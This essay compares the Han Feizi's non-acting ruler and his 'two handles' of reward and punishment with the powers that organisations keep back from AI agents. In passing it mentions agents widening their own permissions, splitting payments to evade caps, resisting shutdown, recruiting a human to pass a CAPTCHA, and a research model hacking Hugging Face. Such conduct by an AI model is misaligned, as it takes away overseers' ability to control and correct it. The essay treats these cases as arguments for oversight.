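# The Han Feizi's Rule by Non-Activity as a Model for Delegating to AI Systems

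## What the Han Feizi means by a ruler who does not act

The *Han Feizi* is a Chinese book of political advice from the third century BCE, most of it meant for kings. Its main advice on kingship is that the ruler should do no administrative work. Ministers propose and carry out the business of the state. The ruler appoints and dismisses them, rewards and punishes them, and compares what they achieve with what they promised. This conduct is called *wuwei*, or non-activity. It combines two habits, staying out of the work and showing no preferences, and both help the ruler keep the decisive powers for himself. People who delegate to AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement) have a similar problem. They cannot do the work themselves or watch every step, so they have to decide which powers to keep.

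### Han Fei and the courts of his time

Han Fei was a prince of the ruling house of Han, a small, poor state in central China unconnected with the later Han dynasty. Burton Watson, who translated twelve chapters of the book as *Han Feizi* (2003), mentions a tentative birth date of around 280 BCE. Almost all the evidence about Han Fei's life comes from a biography that the historian Sima Qian wrote more than a century after his death. According to Sima Qian, he studied under the Confucian philosopher Xunzi, stuttered badly, and turned to writing after his king ignored his letters of advice. The king of Qin, the powerful state to the west, read his essays and admired them. Han Fei went to Qin, where Li Si, a former fellow student who was now a minister, persuaded the king to hand him over for investigation and then sent him poison. He died in prison in 233 BCE.

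Scholars differ on why Han Fei went to Qin. Watson follows the version in which the king of Han sent him as an envoy, hoping to save the state from conquest. In the introduction to a companion to Han Fei's philosophy, Goldin (2013) writes that he left Han to seek a career as a minister in Qin.

Han Fei lived during the Warring States period (453–221 BCE). In earlier centuries hereditary nobles had filled the offices of government, but by his day those families had largely destroyed one another, and kings relied on officials whom they chose for ability and paid with stipends and ranks. The states had also become too large and complex for a king to run in person. He needed ministers, and ministers had ambitions of their own. Great ministerial families had divided the old state of Jin into three kingdoms, one of which was Han, so Han Fei's own ancestors were ministers who had usurped their lord's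 power. Goldin imagines a counsellor greeting a newly crowned king with the words "Congratulations—everyone wants to kill you now" to convey the mood of the book.

The book has 55 chapters, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, all the chapters listed in the Han dynasty's imperial catalogue survive. One man may not have written them all. One chapter contains a memorial under Li Si's name, and two are commentaries on the Daoist classic *Laozi* that Watson assigns to later scholars. The chapters also contradict one another. Most warn the ruler against ministers who study his moods, but "The Difficulties of Persuasion" teaches ministers how to do it. Goldin sees no need for a second author here, because in his view Han Fei changed his avowed opinion to suit his audience. The doubts about authorship extend to chapters 5 and 8, where non-activity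 is most prominent, because they are unusually terse, often rhymed, and full of Daoist vocabulary. Watson nevertheless finds no reason to deny that Han Fei wrote them.

### The ruler in chapters 5 and 8

In chapter 5 of the Han Feizi, "The Way of the Ruler", the ruler leaves both making plans and carrying them out to his ministers. He waits, "empty and still" in Watson's translation, until they come forward with proposals. He notes what they say without correcting or improving it, assigns each minister a task based on what that minister proposed, and later compares the result with the proposal. The Chinese term for this matching of name and result is *xingming*. The ruler then rewards or punishes the minister based on the comparison.

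Han Fei's main reason is that a ruler's preferences are useful information for the people he supervises. If he reveals what he wants, his ministers "will put on the mask that pleases him". If a king says he wants a canal, for example, his ministers will tell him that canals are cheap. He should therefore hide his likes and dislikes. He should also hide his cleverness, because subordinates who can see how much he understands can also see what will get past him. Chapter 6 gives the plainer reason that a ruler who tries to check every office himself will not have enough time in the day. Chapter 5 adds an inducement. Ministers do the work and take the blame for errors, while the ruler takes the credit for success, so a man who is neither wise nor worthy can lead those who are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unabashed appeal to the king's selfishness, meant to make him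 accept the restraint that the rest of the chapter demands.

Chapter 8, "Wielding Power", applies the same posture to listening. The ruler should seem almost drunk, speak last, and let others "deploy themselves" so that he comes to know them. The words "emptiness, stillness, non-action" occur here, and the next sentence in Goldin's translation is about checking and comparing. The ruler stays still to leave the evidence undisturbed. He is also in constant conflict with his ministers. The chapter quotes a saying, credited to the mythical Yellow Emperor, that superiors and inferiors fight a hundred battles a day. The ruler fights with "gauges and measures", while the ministers form cliques. Han Fei compares ministers to tigers, but says they become human again when laws and punishments are reliable.

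This use of *wuwei* differs from what a reader of Daoist literature would expect. The American sinologist Herrlee Creel separated two meanings of the word within Daoism itself. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist work of stories and arguments, it is the attitude of someone who has no wish to take part in human affairs. In the *Laozi* it is also a technique for gaining more control over them. Han Fei's ruler retires deep into his palace because he can observe better from there and because familiarity would weaken him, not because he wants to withdraw from human affairs. Watson argues that writers of Han Fei's school had rejected religion and morality as ways of glorifying a king, so they borrowed the language of the Daoist sage, whose absolute understanding parallels the ruler's absolute power. He compares the resulting ruler to the head of a great modern corporation, who sits in the innermost office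 and "quietly initials things". The argument for non-activity depends little on the Daoist cosmology in these chapters, because the ruler's need to hide his preferences and his lack of time to do everything himself are sufficient reasons for it.

Confucius also praised a king who did nothing. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, the legendary Shun rules well merely by correcting his own conduct and taking his seat facing south, the ruler's position. Shun's virtue creates order, with help from good ministers. Han Fei expected very little from virtue, and his inactive king, unlike Shun, may be mediocre. Han Fei counted no more than ten honest and trustworthy men for hundreds of offices, and he thought that a government which depends on a sage works only when a sage happens to be on the throne.

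### Shen Buhai and the "supreme arbiter"

Non-activity as a method of administration was already about a century old when Han Fei adopted it. Shen Buhai, who died in 337 BCE, had been chancellor of Han Fei's state, and fragments of his book survive. In one of them, the ruler controls policy while the ministers manage affairs, and speaking ten times and being right ten times is a minister's accomplishment, not part of ruling. A philosophy page at the University of Hong Kong, *Shen Buhai*, describes a ruler who attends to his ministers' abilities and accomplishments but leaves the details of their duties to them. He keeps the power of life and death, and he has no favourite minister, because a favourite would replace him in all but name. Shen likened such a ruler to a mirror or a pair of scales, which do nothing but show what is ugly and what is heavy. He advised concealment because people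 prepare defences against a ruler who is visibly intelligent and delude one who is visibly stupid, and Han Fei would repeat this reasoning.

Scholars dispute where Shen got the idea. The Hong Kong page treats *wuwei* as a loan from Daoism, but Creel, in an essay in *What Is Taoism?* (1970), thought the Daoists may have borrowed it from Shen. Most of the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi* appears to be later than Shen, and his fragments use words such as *dao*, "the Way", without the metaphysics that Daoists attached to them. These texts can't be dated precisely enough to settle the matter, and Roger Ames, another sinologist, regarded all attempts to find the origin as strained speculation. The question matters less for understanding the *Han Feizi*. Creel pointed out that the book refers to Shen Buhai, not the *Laozi*, for this use of the term, and the substance of its advice is recognisably Shen's.

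Reference works sometimes describe the non-active ruler as a "supreme arbiter" who keeps the essential power "firmly in his grasp" and leaves the details to ministers. This description comes from Creel's account of Shen Buhai in his 1961 essay "The Fa-chia: 'Legalists' or 'Administrators'?", reprinted in *What Is Taoism?*. It is a modern historian's summary of a line of thought that Han Fei inherited, not a phrase from the *Han Feizi*. Creel believed that this conception deeply influenced Chinese monarchy. His best evidence is that the early Han emperors, down to the reign of Emperor Wu (141–87 BCE), confined themselves chiefly to appointing and dismissing high officials.

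### Standards, techniques and position

A king who merely stopped working would be at his ministers' mercy. In Han Fei's view, a set of arrangements drawn from earlier writers makes non-activity possible. He took *fa* from Shang Yang, the reformer who had made Qin a military power, *shu* from Shen Buhai, and *shi* from Shen Dao. Western writers have long called the whole tradition "Legalism", but the name is misleading because it covers only *fa* and translates it too narrowly.

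*Fa* are public, impersonal standards, including laws, that the state uses to choose and judge its officials. Early writers associated the word with precision tools such as compasses, set squares and weights, which give a reliable result whoever uses them. Han Fei wanted *fa* written down, kept in government offices and published, so that even the lowliest subject would understand them. The ruler may change a standard when circumstances require it, but he may not make exceptions for favourites. Goldin defines *fa* more narrowly, as "an impersonal administrative technique of determining rewards and punishments" according to true merit.

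*Shu* are the techniques by which the ruler supervises officials. Many would look ordinary in a modern office, such as giving each post definite responsibilities and demanding performance that fits the title. Others are tricks, including Chapter 30's advice to issue confusing edicts and to say the opposite of what one means. In Han Fei's view, laws work best when everyone can see them, and techniques work best when nobody can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a real friction between the two. Part of that friction disappears if officials know the standard they must meet but not when or how the ruler will check, though the confusing edicts remain hard to reconcile with published law. The boundary between *shu* and *fa* is also not firm, since Watson places the matching of name and result under *shu* and Goldin calls it a technique of *fa*.

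*Shi* is the power that belongs to the ruler's position. Subjects obey him because he is king, whatever his ability. Shen Dao had argued that a state needs a single source of authority more than it needs a good one, and that even bad laws are better than none. Han Fei defended and refined this idea in chapter 40. The weakness of positional power is that a king can give it away without noticing. If he lets a minister hand out rewards or punishments (Han Fei's "two handles" of government), people will start to defer to the minister, and the king will keep only his title.

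In chapter 40, Han Fei also says that he designed this system for average rulers. He thought most rulers were neither sages nor monsters, and that hereditary succession would keep producing such men. An average ruler's orders have force because of his position. With standards, he does not have to judge character, which he would do badly, and techniques let him find out whether his officials are keeping to the standards. He needs all three, because without standards he would reward whomever he liked, and his ministers would soon learn to win his favor. Without techniques, he would know only what his ministers chose to report, however good his standards were.

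The system therefore requires the ruler not to act, which takes a lot of self-control. He must trust nobody, including his wife and son. According to Goldin, the book even advises him to sleep alone, in case he talks in his sleep and reveals his plans. The *Han Feizi* is full of anecdotes about kings who ignored good advice and ruined their states, so whoever wrote it can hardly have expected most rulers to be so disciplined. Depending on such self-control is a central problem for a system designed for average rulers, and some modern scholars doubt that a man who followed it would be ruling at all.

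### AI agents and the people they act for

AI textbooks define an "agent" as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which includes a thermostat. The term now usually has a narrower meaning, an AI system that opens files, runs programs, sends messages, looks at what happened and chooses its next step. A chatbot only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, recalls that in late 2024 Anthropic released an agent that operates a computer, and that Google had built a prototype assistant to work across phones and glasses. Kolt thought such agents would be everywhere and that only the timing was in question. Two years on, companies use them for routine work.

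In law and economics, an agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An AI agent often has several principals. Suppose an insurer builds a claims service on a licensed model. The developer trained the model and set some things it should refuse to do for anyone. The insurer, as the deploying organisation, wrote the standing instructions and decides what the agent can access. The customer, as the user, types a request and wants a claim paid. All three direct the agent, and their wishes can conflict.

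Han Fei's model does not allow for this, because his minister has one master. Shen Dao, part of the tradition Han Fei drew on, held that harm comes from shared authority, not single authority. Anyone who wants to apply the model to an AI agent must first decide which principal has final authority over each decision. In the insurer's case, the developer may have final authority over what the AI will never do, and the insurer over how much the company pays out.

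Delegation begins with instructions, mostly written in ordinary language. They always leave gaps, which the agent fills by deciding, for example, which documents to ask for or in what order to work through the claims. The choices it may make without asking are its operational discretion. To do anything beyond writing text, the agent needs tools, which are programs it can use, such as the claims database, an email account and the payment system. Permissions determine what it can do with each tool. The insurer might let the agent read policy records but not alter them, and prepare a large payment but not release it.

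Releasing large payments is then a reserved power, one that the principal keeps and the agent cannot use. The insurer has kept the power if the payment system blocks the agent's request, but if the insurer has only written "do not release large payments" in the instructions, the agent still holds the power and the insurer is relying on it to comply. A well-designed service also provides for escalation, in which the agent refers a decision to a person before acting.

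Some agents can pass parts of a task to sub-agents, which may be copies of the same model or different models. The claims agent might start a sub-agent for each hospital bill in a file and write its instructions. The claims agent is then also delegating, and possibly nobody at the insurer has read those instructions.

### Why compare them, and who has done so

Han Fei's ruler resembles a manager of AI agents more closely than his ministers resemble the agents. Han Fei wrote for a ruler who may be less able than his subordinates, cannot inspect everything they do, and cannot take their loyalty for granted, and he looked for arrangements that would work anyway. A manager whose agent reads faster and knows more about the subject than she does has reason to look for the same kind of arrangements. But Han Fei's arrangements work on men who covet riches and rank and dread punishment, and his psychology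 of ministers doesn't help us decide whether an AI agent has anything corresponding to those motives.

A web search and a search of a large preprint archive in December 2026 found no author who applies Han Fei's doctrine to AI. Parallels between his ministers and AI agents are therefore inferences that seem to have little or no scholarly literature behind them. They can suggest arrangements worth trying, but only evidence about AI agents can show whether they work.

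The closest work is a personal blog post, *Cyber Confucianism*, which applies a rival Chinese tradition. *Cyber Confucianism* asks who may call on whom when there are a million agents, who arbitrates when they disagree, and how trainers, deployers and users should divide accountability. It favours Confucian answers, including internalised values and precisely defined roles, and sets Legalism aside as order maintained by violence. That description is fair to Han Fei's punishments but leaves out his techniques of supervision, the part of his work most obviously relevant to those questions.

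Elsner's *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (*AI & Society*, 2024) compares AI systems with states in general and disputes the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would have no historical precedent. In Elsner's view, the best candidates for practical superintelligence are systems made of many agents, and states already unite different intelligences to reach goals beyond any individual. States can therefore serve as a model for principal-agent problems, in which an agent's aims differ from those of whoever it acts for, and for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and power. Elsner draws remedies from Western political theory, namely the liberal idea of checks and balances and the account of legitimacy given by the twentieth-century political theorist Hannah Arendt. Both describe how the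 preferences of a state's constituents constrain what it does.

Elsner's analogy has a different scale from one based on the *Han Feizi*. Elsner compares the AI system to a whole state and asks how the state's members can restrain it. Han Fei looked at one relationship inside the state, between the ruler and his officials, and wanted the ruler to be restrained only by himself. The two differ most clearly on how many people make decisions. Elsner warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of decision-makers who take part in a state's actions, whereas in Han Fei's design the final decision already belongs to one person.

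## Which powers must not be handed over

Han Fei opens chapter 7 of the *Han Feizi*, "The Two Handles", with the claim that an enlightened ruler controls his ministers by punishment and favour alone. Punishment means mutilation and death, and favour means honours and rewards. Ministers fear punishment and hope for favour, so they follow whoever can hand them out. A tiger overpowers a dog because it has claws and teeth, Han Fei writes, and if it let the dog use them, the dog would win. (In chapter 8 the tigers are the ministers, but here the tiger is the ruler.)

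Han Fei's test is strict: a ruler can lose the handles of reward and punishment even if no minister seizes them. If he rewards and punishes on his ministers' advice, people will fear the ministers and despise him, presumably because they can see whose opinion counts. In chapter 6 Han Fei goes further and forbids ministers to hand out even favours that the law allows.

### Two rulers who each lost one handle

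Tian Chang, a high minister of the state of Qi, took over the power to grant favours from his ruler, Duke Jian. He asked the duke for titles and stipends and gave them to other ministers. He also used an extra-large measure when he gave out grain to the common people and, according to a tradition in Watson's notes to the *Han Feizi*, the standard measure when he collected grain as tax. The titles and stipends came from the duke, but the ministers owed them to Tian Chang. In 481 BCE Tian Chang assassinated the duke.

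Zihan, a minister in the state of Song, took over punishment by offering to do an unpleasant job. He proposed that his ruler give out gifts, which people enjoy, while Zihan handled punishments and death sentences, which people hate. The ruler agreed and ended up intimidated by his minister. Watson knows of no other record of the incident, so it is better evidence of Han Fei's reasoning than of what happened in Song.

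Each ruler gave up one handle, and keeping the other did not save him. Han Fei doesn't explain exactly why, but the stories suggest it was because a ruler needs other people to carry out his rewards and punishments. Duke Jian could still order an execution, but the officials who would have had to arrest Tian Chang may well have owed Tian Chang their titles. The ruler of Song could still give presents, but these were little use to someone Zihan could put to death. Once subordinates depend on a minister for rewards or fear his punishments, the ruler can't rely on them to use the other handle for him.

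The *Guanzi* is a collection of essays from the fourth to second centuries BCE that tradition credits to a much earlier statesman. In its chapter "Relying on law", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clear-sighted monarch keeps six levers: to give life, to kill, to enrich, to impoverish, to ennoble and to depreciate. These are the two handles divided among life, wealth and rank. The division is useful because a minister can build a following with only part of a handle. In Han Fei's account, Tian Chang won support with rank and wealth, without using the power to spare lives.

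### Six powers to keep from an AI agent

Han Fei's question about what makes people obey a minister has a fairly direct counterpart for AI agents. An agent works among computer systems, which comply more readily than courtiers and do not have to be won over with grain. A payment system, for example, carries out any permitted request that comes with valid credentials, the passwords and digital keys that identify who is asking. Neither the Chinese texts nor Kolt supplies a list of powers to withhold, so the one below is an inference from how agents work. The *Guanzi*'s levers suggest most of it, with rank corresponding to permissions, wealth to spending, and life and death to creating agents and shutting them down. The list also needs the evaluation of the agent's work, and the agent's own instructions and training, because an agent might be able to change these whereas a minister could not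 rewrite his own character.

Control over credentials and permissions comes first because the other limits depend on it. If the insurer's claims agent can widen its own permissions, it can remove a block on large payments whenever the block interferes with a task. The agent needs credentials to work, but it should not be able to issue them, extend them or pass them to anyone else, as Tian Chang did with titles. When a task needs more access, the agent can ask, and a person can grant it for that task only.

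Spending limits are easy to get wrong. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves nearly everything open, including the website, the kinds of transaction and the customers. The $100,000 is a firm limit only if the account contains no more than that and the agent cannot borrow. An agent can get around a cap on single payments by dividing a large purchase into small ones, so the principal also needs to limit the total. Computing time should count as spending, since an agent can use it to do more of everything else. Han Fei likewise lists ministers' control of the state's wealth among the five ways a ruler can be blocked, and in chapter 8 he warns against making any man rich enough to turn on his master.

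An agent that can edit its standing instructions can delete every limit that exists only in writing. It might do so without bad intent, for instance while resolving contradictions between its rules. Training has a broader effect, because it changes what a model tends to do under any instructions. If an agent chooses the examples that train its successor, it can pass on its mistakes, and the people in charge may find nothing in the instructions to explain them. An agent can reasonably propose changes to its instructions or training, but a person who understands the changes should make them.

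The common law of agency offers a starting point for deciding when an AI agent may create other agents. An agent normally may not appoint a subagent. Kolt gives two exceptions. The agent may appoint one if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if it must act in an emergency to protect the principal and cannot reach them. Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or to the human principal as well. Han Fei would surely have insisted that it report to the principal, because officials who answer only to a minister are the beginning of a clique. The limit has to cover hiring people too. Kolt recalls that researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out. Subagents should also share their creator's budget and have no wider permissions than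 it has, or an agent could get round its limits by creating more agents.

If an agent evaluates its own work, the principal is like a ruler who rewards and punishes on a minister's advice. The insurer would extend or withdraw the agent's permissions based on the agent's own verdict. A second AI system can judge the work instead, but a copy of the same model is likely to overlook the same mistakes.

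Shutdown is the nearest thing to the ruler's power over life and death. The agent should have no way to refuse, delay or undo it, and the command has to reach every sub-agent. Kolt points out that stopping an agent may also be too disruptive if it runs something important. An insurer with no staff left who can process claims could hardly shut down the agent that processes them, because claims would stop being processed. To keep the power of shutdown, an organization therefore also needs to keep some trained people or an older system that still works.

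### Who holds each power

In the insurer's claims service, the user, the deploying company and the developer hold different parts of these powers. The division depends on contracts and software, but a typical one might look like this.

| Power | User | Deploying company | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and permissions | Access to the user's own accounts | Access to the company's systems | Access to the model |
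| Spending | The user's own money | The company's money and the total budget | Limits on the computing it supplies |
| Instructions and training | The request | Standing instructions | Training of the model |
| Further agents | Usually nothing | Whether the service may create them, and how many | Limits on simultaneous use of the model |
| Evaluation | Whether the result meets the request | Audits across many cases | Tests of the model before release |
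| Shutdown | The user's own task | The whole service | The model, for every customer |

As long as the developer keeps the underlying model on its own machines, only the developer can retrain it or withdraw it from every customer. If the insurer instead downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, the insurer can retrain its copy and the developer cannot switch that copy off. The insurer then holds the developer's powers over that copy, but may lack the expertise to use them.

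The user has the least power over the agent. A customer can withdraw her claim, but she cannot see the standing instructions or check whether the agent treats other customers better. The person the agent appears to work for may therefore have very little control over it.

### Who is the ruler when the powers are divided?

In chapter 6 of the *Han Feizi*, Han Fei writes that authority should never reside in two places. Watson gets this wording by changing one character in the text, but the next clause, which forbids joint use of the power of decree, makes much the same point. Like Shen Dao, Han Fei opposes sharing authority because he thinks it does harm.

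AI agents provide a more specific reason to give each power a single owner, as Han Fei's rule requires. Suppose the insurer tells the agent to keep medical records inside the company, and a customer tells it to send her file to her lawyer. If nobody has ranked the two instructions, the agent has to settle a dispute between the people who are supposed to direct it. Assigning each power to one owner avoids this. The insurer could have final authority over how records leave its systems, and the customer over whether to pursue the claim.

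The rule does not settle whose interests the owner of a power should serve. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can be well aligned for one principal and misaligned for another, so it makes little sense to call it aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix divides principals into "shareholders", who include developers, companies, regulators and users, and "stakeholders", the people whom the system affects. The groups overlap, but the most serious misalignment arises where they are different people.

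One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing. Models trained on arrest records send police to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, which leads to more arrests and more patrols. The residents have the least chance to correct the model. In the claims service, a pedestrian hit by an insured driver is in a similar position, because the agent may decide how much she receives but she does not appear in any column of the table.

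LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions keep negotiating between such interests and affected people can contest decisions. Kolt also rejects single-minded loyalty to the user as the goal, because an agent that serves one person perfectly may harm everyone else in doing so. The law already covers some agents who serve several principals. A trustee, for example, may have to treat all the beneficiaries of a trust impartially. Kolt nevertheless leaves open who an AI agent's principal should be, and describes an awkward case in which two customers' agents negotiate a price with each other while one company runs both. By Han Fei's rule the company would be the ruler, which would give both customers reason to worry.

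The tradition that Han Fei drew on separated who decides from who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shen Dao's view that the Son of Heaven, the supreme king, exists for the sake of the realm and not the realm for him. But Han Fei left it to the king to restrain himself, whereas courts and regulators can overrule companies. Han Fei would have accepted only a single owner for each power, but an AI deployment seems to need an outside authority over the owners as well.

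### Ministers serve for gain

The analogy is weakest on motive. Han Fei's ministers serve only for gain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this makes them manageable, because they will serve faithfully as long as the ruler controls the rewards and punishments. Control of these two handles prevents a rival from gathering followers and gives each minister a reason to do his work, but only the first function carries over easily to AI.

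Developers do train models with something called reward. In one common method, a program scores what the model does, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is closer to breeding an animal than to paying an employee. Training can produce a model that expects or wants reward, but a principal cannot count on that, so promising a model a reward may have no effect.

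LaCroix goes further, claiming that an AI agent has no inherent values, because people program its objectives. This seems too strong, since a model can learn something different from what its developers specified. But the claim is a useful corrective to the assumption that an agent will share a minister's desires.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work well on AI agents. Incentives such as profit shares align the agent's interests with the principal's, and an AI agent may have no interests to align. Developers could try to give it some, but an agent that cared about its own money would have the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence. A bonus would not stop a customer service agent from misstating company policy in an unfamiliar situation.

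Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can work at great speed and scale, often on tasks whose results are hard to judge. People are also poor monitors of systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but Kolt warns that they are open to the same failures, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The prospects for monitoring may still be better than this suggests, because people overseeing AI agents have two advantages that Han Fei's ruler lacked. Kolt notes that AI agents can keep detailed automatic records of their activities, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

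The two handles, reward and punishment, fail most clearly in enforcement. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter an agent that does not value money, freedom or reputation. An agent that did value its freedom would be worse, in Kolt's view, because it would have a reason to resist shutdown. But the companies that build and run agents do care about money and reputation, so reward and punishment can still work on them, for example through liability law or the insurer's contract with the developer.

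The economic theory of principals and agents is only somewhat useful for understanding AI. In this theory, "agency rents" are the extra benefits an agent can extract because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex or the agent has private information, and to fall when agents compete. AI agents could raise rents by taking on harder tasks, or lower them because they are easy to copy, which could increase competition.

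The theory is much less informative about disasters. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. Few include a principal who is less capable than the agent, and small changes in the assumptions can alter the results. Agency rents also don't measure what an agent later does with its gains. They might include the stipends Tian Chang obtained from the duke, but not the duke's assassination.

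One branch of the theory leaves out pay and studies how a principal should restrict an agent's choices. It fits AI agents better because it does not require them to want a wage. But it assumes the restrictions hold, and whether they do is an engineering question.

### Powers that work without a motive

Limits on credentials, spending, sub-agents and changes to instructions do not depend on the agent's motives if a system outside the agent enforces them. The payment system blocks a payment over the limit whether the agent is greedy, mistaken or indifferent. Shutdown works the same way if it cuts off the agent's computing or access rather than just asking the agent to stop.

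These limits are worth having even for an agent with no ambitions. LaCroix points out that an agent with exactly the same aims as its principal can still do what the principal does not want when one of them knows things the other does not.

But the limits work only if the agent cannot get round them. A very capable agent might find a flaw in the payment system or persuade an employee to release the money. Motive then matters again, because an agent with a reason to look for a way round the limits is more likely to find one.

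Control of training does not require the agent to have a motive either, because the developer changes the agent directly instead of bargaining with it, although the results can be hard to predict. The insurer can still use evaluation to decide whether to keep, restrict or replace the agent, and a better replacement improves the service even if no agent fears being replaced. But the insurer loses the deterrence Han Fei relied on when he expected ministers to behave well because they could foresee their punishment. A shutdown threat in an AI agent's instructions may not deter it, so the insurer should not count such threats among its reserved powers.

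## Appointing, promoting and dismissing

Han Fei expected a ruler who relied on his own judgement to appoint the wrong men, even if he kept the power of appointment. In chapter 6 of the *Han Feizi*, the enlightened ruler therefore lets the law (*fa*, or public standards) "select men for him" and weigh their merits.

### Promotion by record

Han Fei argues that promoting men for their good reputation teaches officials to court the colleagues and subordinates who can praise them, rather than to serve the ruler. Officials will form cliques, which will hide their members' faults and take control of appointments. Honest men have no clique to protect them, so they will go into hiding. Han Fei writes that the court of a doomed state has "no men" in it, meaning that it has as many officials as before but none of them works for the ruler.

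The ruler's own impressions are no better. In chapter 50, Han Fei recalls that Confucius accepted one disciple for his gentlemanly looks and another for his elegant speech, and was wrong about both. He adds that kings are easier to fool than Confucius, and that the orators of his own day were more fluent than the second disciple. Zhao trusted an eloquent general, and Qin's army defeated him at Changping in 260 BCE.

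Han Fei's remedy is to give an official a post and examine what he achieves, which lets even a man of mediocre judgement tell whether the official is stupid or wise. He compares this to testing a sword. Even a famous swordsmith cannot vouch for a sword from the colour of its metal, but anyone can see that it is sharp once it has cut the heads off water birds. Men who do well move up, so the prime minister of a well-run state has served as a district magistrate, and its great generals have risen from the ranks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts clear rules of promotion and demotion among the impersonal norms that the whole *fa* tradition wanted in government.

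Choosing ministers by their record does not explain how to make a first appointment, since a newcomer has no record. Matching name and result partly solves this problem, because a newcomer can earn his first task with a proposal.

### Xunzi's case for trusting ministers

Han Fei's teacher Xunzi also wanted an inactive ruler, but he thought the ruler's main task was to find worthy ministers and trust them. *Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines 2013) describes Xunzi's ideal as a state that able aides run in the ruler's name and under his nominal control. In chapter 12 of the *Xunzi*, the ruler works hard to find the right man and rests once he has employed him.

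Xunzi's best argument is that standards need good people to apply them. The methods of Yi, a legendary archer, survived him, but few people could shoot like him. A good official can extend an incomplete standard to a case that nobody foresaw, while a bad one will misapply even a complete one. Tallies and contracts, for example, exist to create trust, but if the ruler is fond of scheming, his officials will use them to cheat. This is awkward for Han Fei, whose ruler often schemes. Xunzi would still test candidates by exposing them to pleasure, profit, anger and danger to see whether they kept to their principles.

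Han Fei's best reply is that a state has hundreds of offices to fill, so it needs methods that work on ordinary men. A fletcher who waited for wood to grow straight would not make one arrow in a hundred generations. Even if he found a naturally straight piece, he would not prize it, because an archer needs more than one shot. An ordinary ruler may also fail to recognise a worthy minister. Xunzi could answer that somebody has to run Han Fei's trials, and that a dishonest examiner will pass his friends. Both systems seem to need a few reliable people near the top, and Xunzi at least explains how they become reliable, through a long moral education.

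The historical record partly supports Xunzi. By the counts Pines cites, subordinates murdered only six rulers in the Warring States period, compared with well over fifty in the period before it. Pines infers that the treachery Han Fei treated as normal was exceptional. But the number may have fallen because kings had adopted controls like those Han Fei recommended, so the decline does not show that ministers deserved trust.

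In some chapters Han Fei puts his hope in loyal ministers. Chapter 14 opens with his usual warnings about treachery, then urges the ruler to give high office to men who understand the techniques of government. He says they will clarify the laws, obstruct treacherous colleagues and even instruct the ruler. Shang Yang is one of his examples. Pines calls this a U-turn, and points out that Han Fei never explains how such men overcome the selfishness he finds in everyone else.

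Chapter 14 also departs from the career ladder of chapter 50 by praising rulers who raised commoners directly to the highest posts. Both chapters judge ministers by results, since Han Fei measures a minister's loyalty by the success of the state. But the ruler in chapter 14 sees those results only after handing over a great deal of power.

### Trying out an AI agent

Companies that buy AI agents can easily make the mistakes Han Fei describes. A model may owe its reputation to publicity, and its fluent writing is poor evidence that it can process claims. On Han Fei's principles, the insurer with the claims service would first write down a standard, then run the agent on old claims whose correct outcomes the insurer knows, and use the results to decide whether to appoint it.

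Developers run their own trials. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the process into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When its staff start using a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (how well it does what people want) and monitors it closely. When the public starts using the model, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

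An AI model can do damage before anyone appoints it to anything, whereas a man waiting for office had little power to abuse. In 2026 one of OpenAI's internal research models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Thurrott, *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*). OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts, until 28 August. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI used an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

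OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra in steps, starting with selected organisations and planning to add paying users within days. These steps gave more people access to the model but did not expand what it could do without asking, and a few days is a short time to build a record. A company that wants to give an agent more autonomy in stages therefore has to plan those stages itself.

The insurer might begin by having the agent draft decisions while employees make the final ones. If the drafts prove good enough over several months, the agent could pay small claims alone while employees check a sample, and later pay larger ones. The insurer should set the threshold for each step in advance, including any step back down. Otherwise a manager who likes the agent, or who needs to cut costs, will decide for herself when the agent moves up or down.

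The record also needs to be long. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 small claims without a serious error. If the claims are alike and independent, the insurer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would handle 1,000 claims without a serious error only about 5 per cent of the time. At a million claims a year, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 serious errors.

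### Good character or a good record

Developers also try to make models that deserve trust, which is closer to Xunzi's approach. Anthropic trains its model Claude using a published constitution that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because rules don't cover every situation, which is nearly the same argument Xunzi made about standards.

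Anthropic puts great weight on Claude's character, but it also keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because training might have produced bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, so the arrangement resembles a period of probation.

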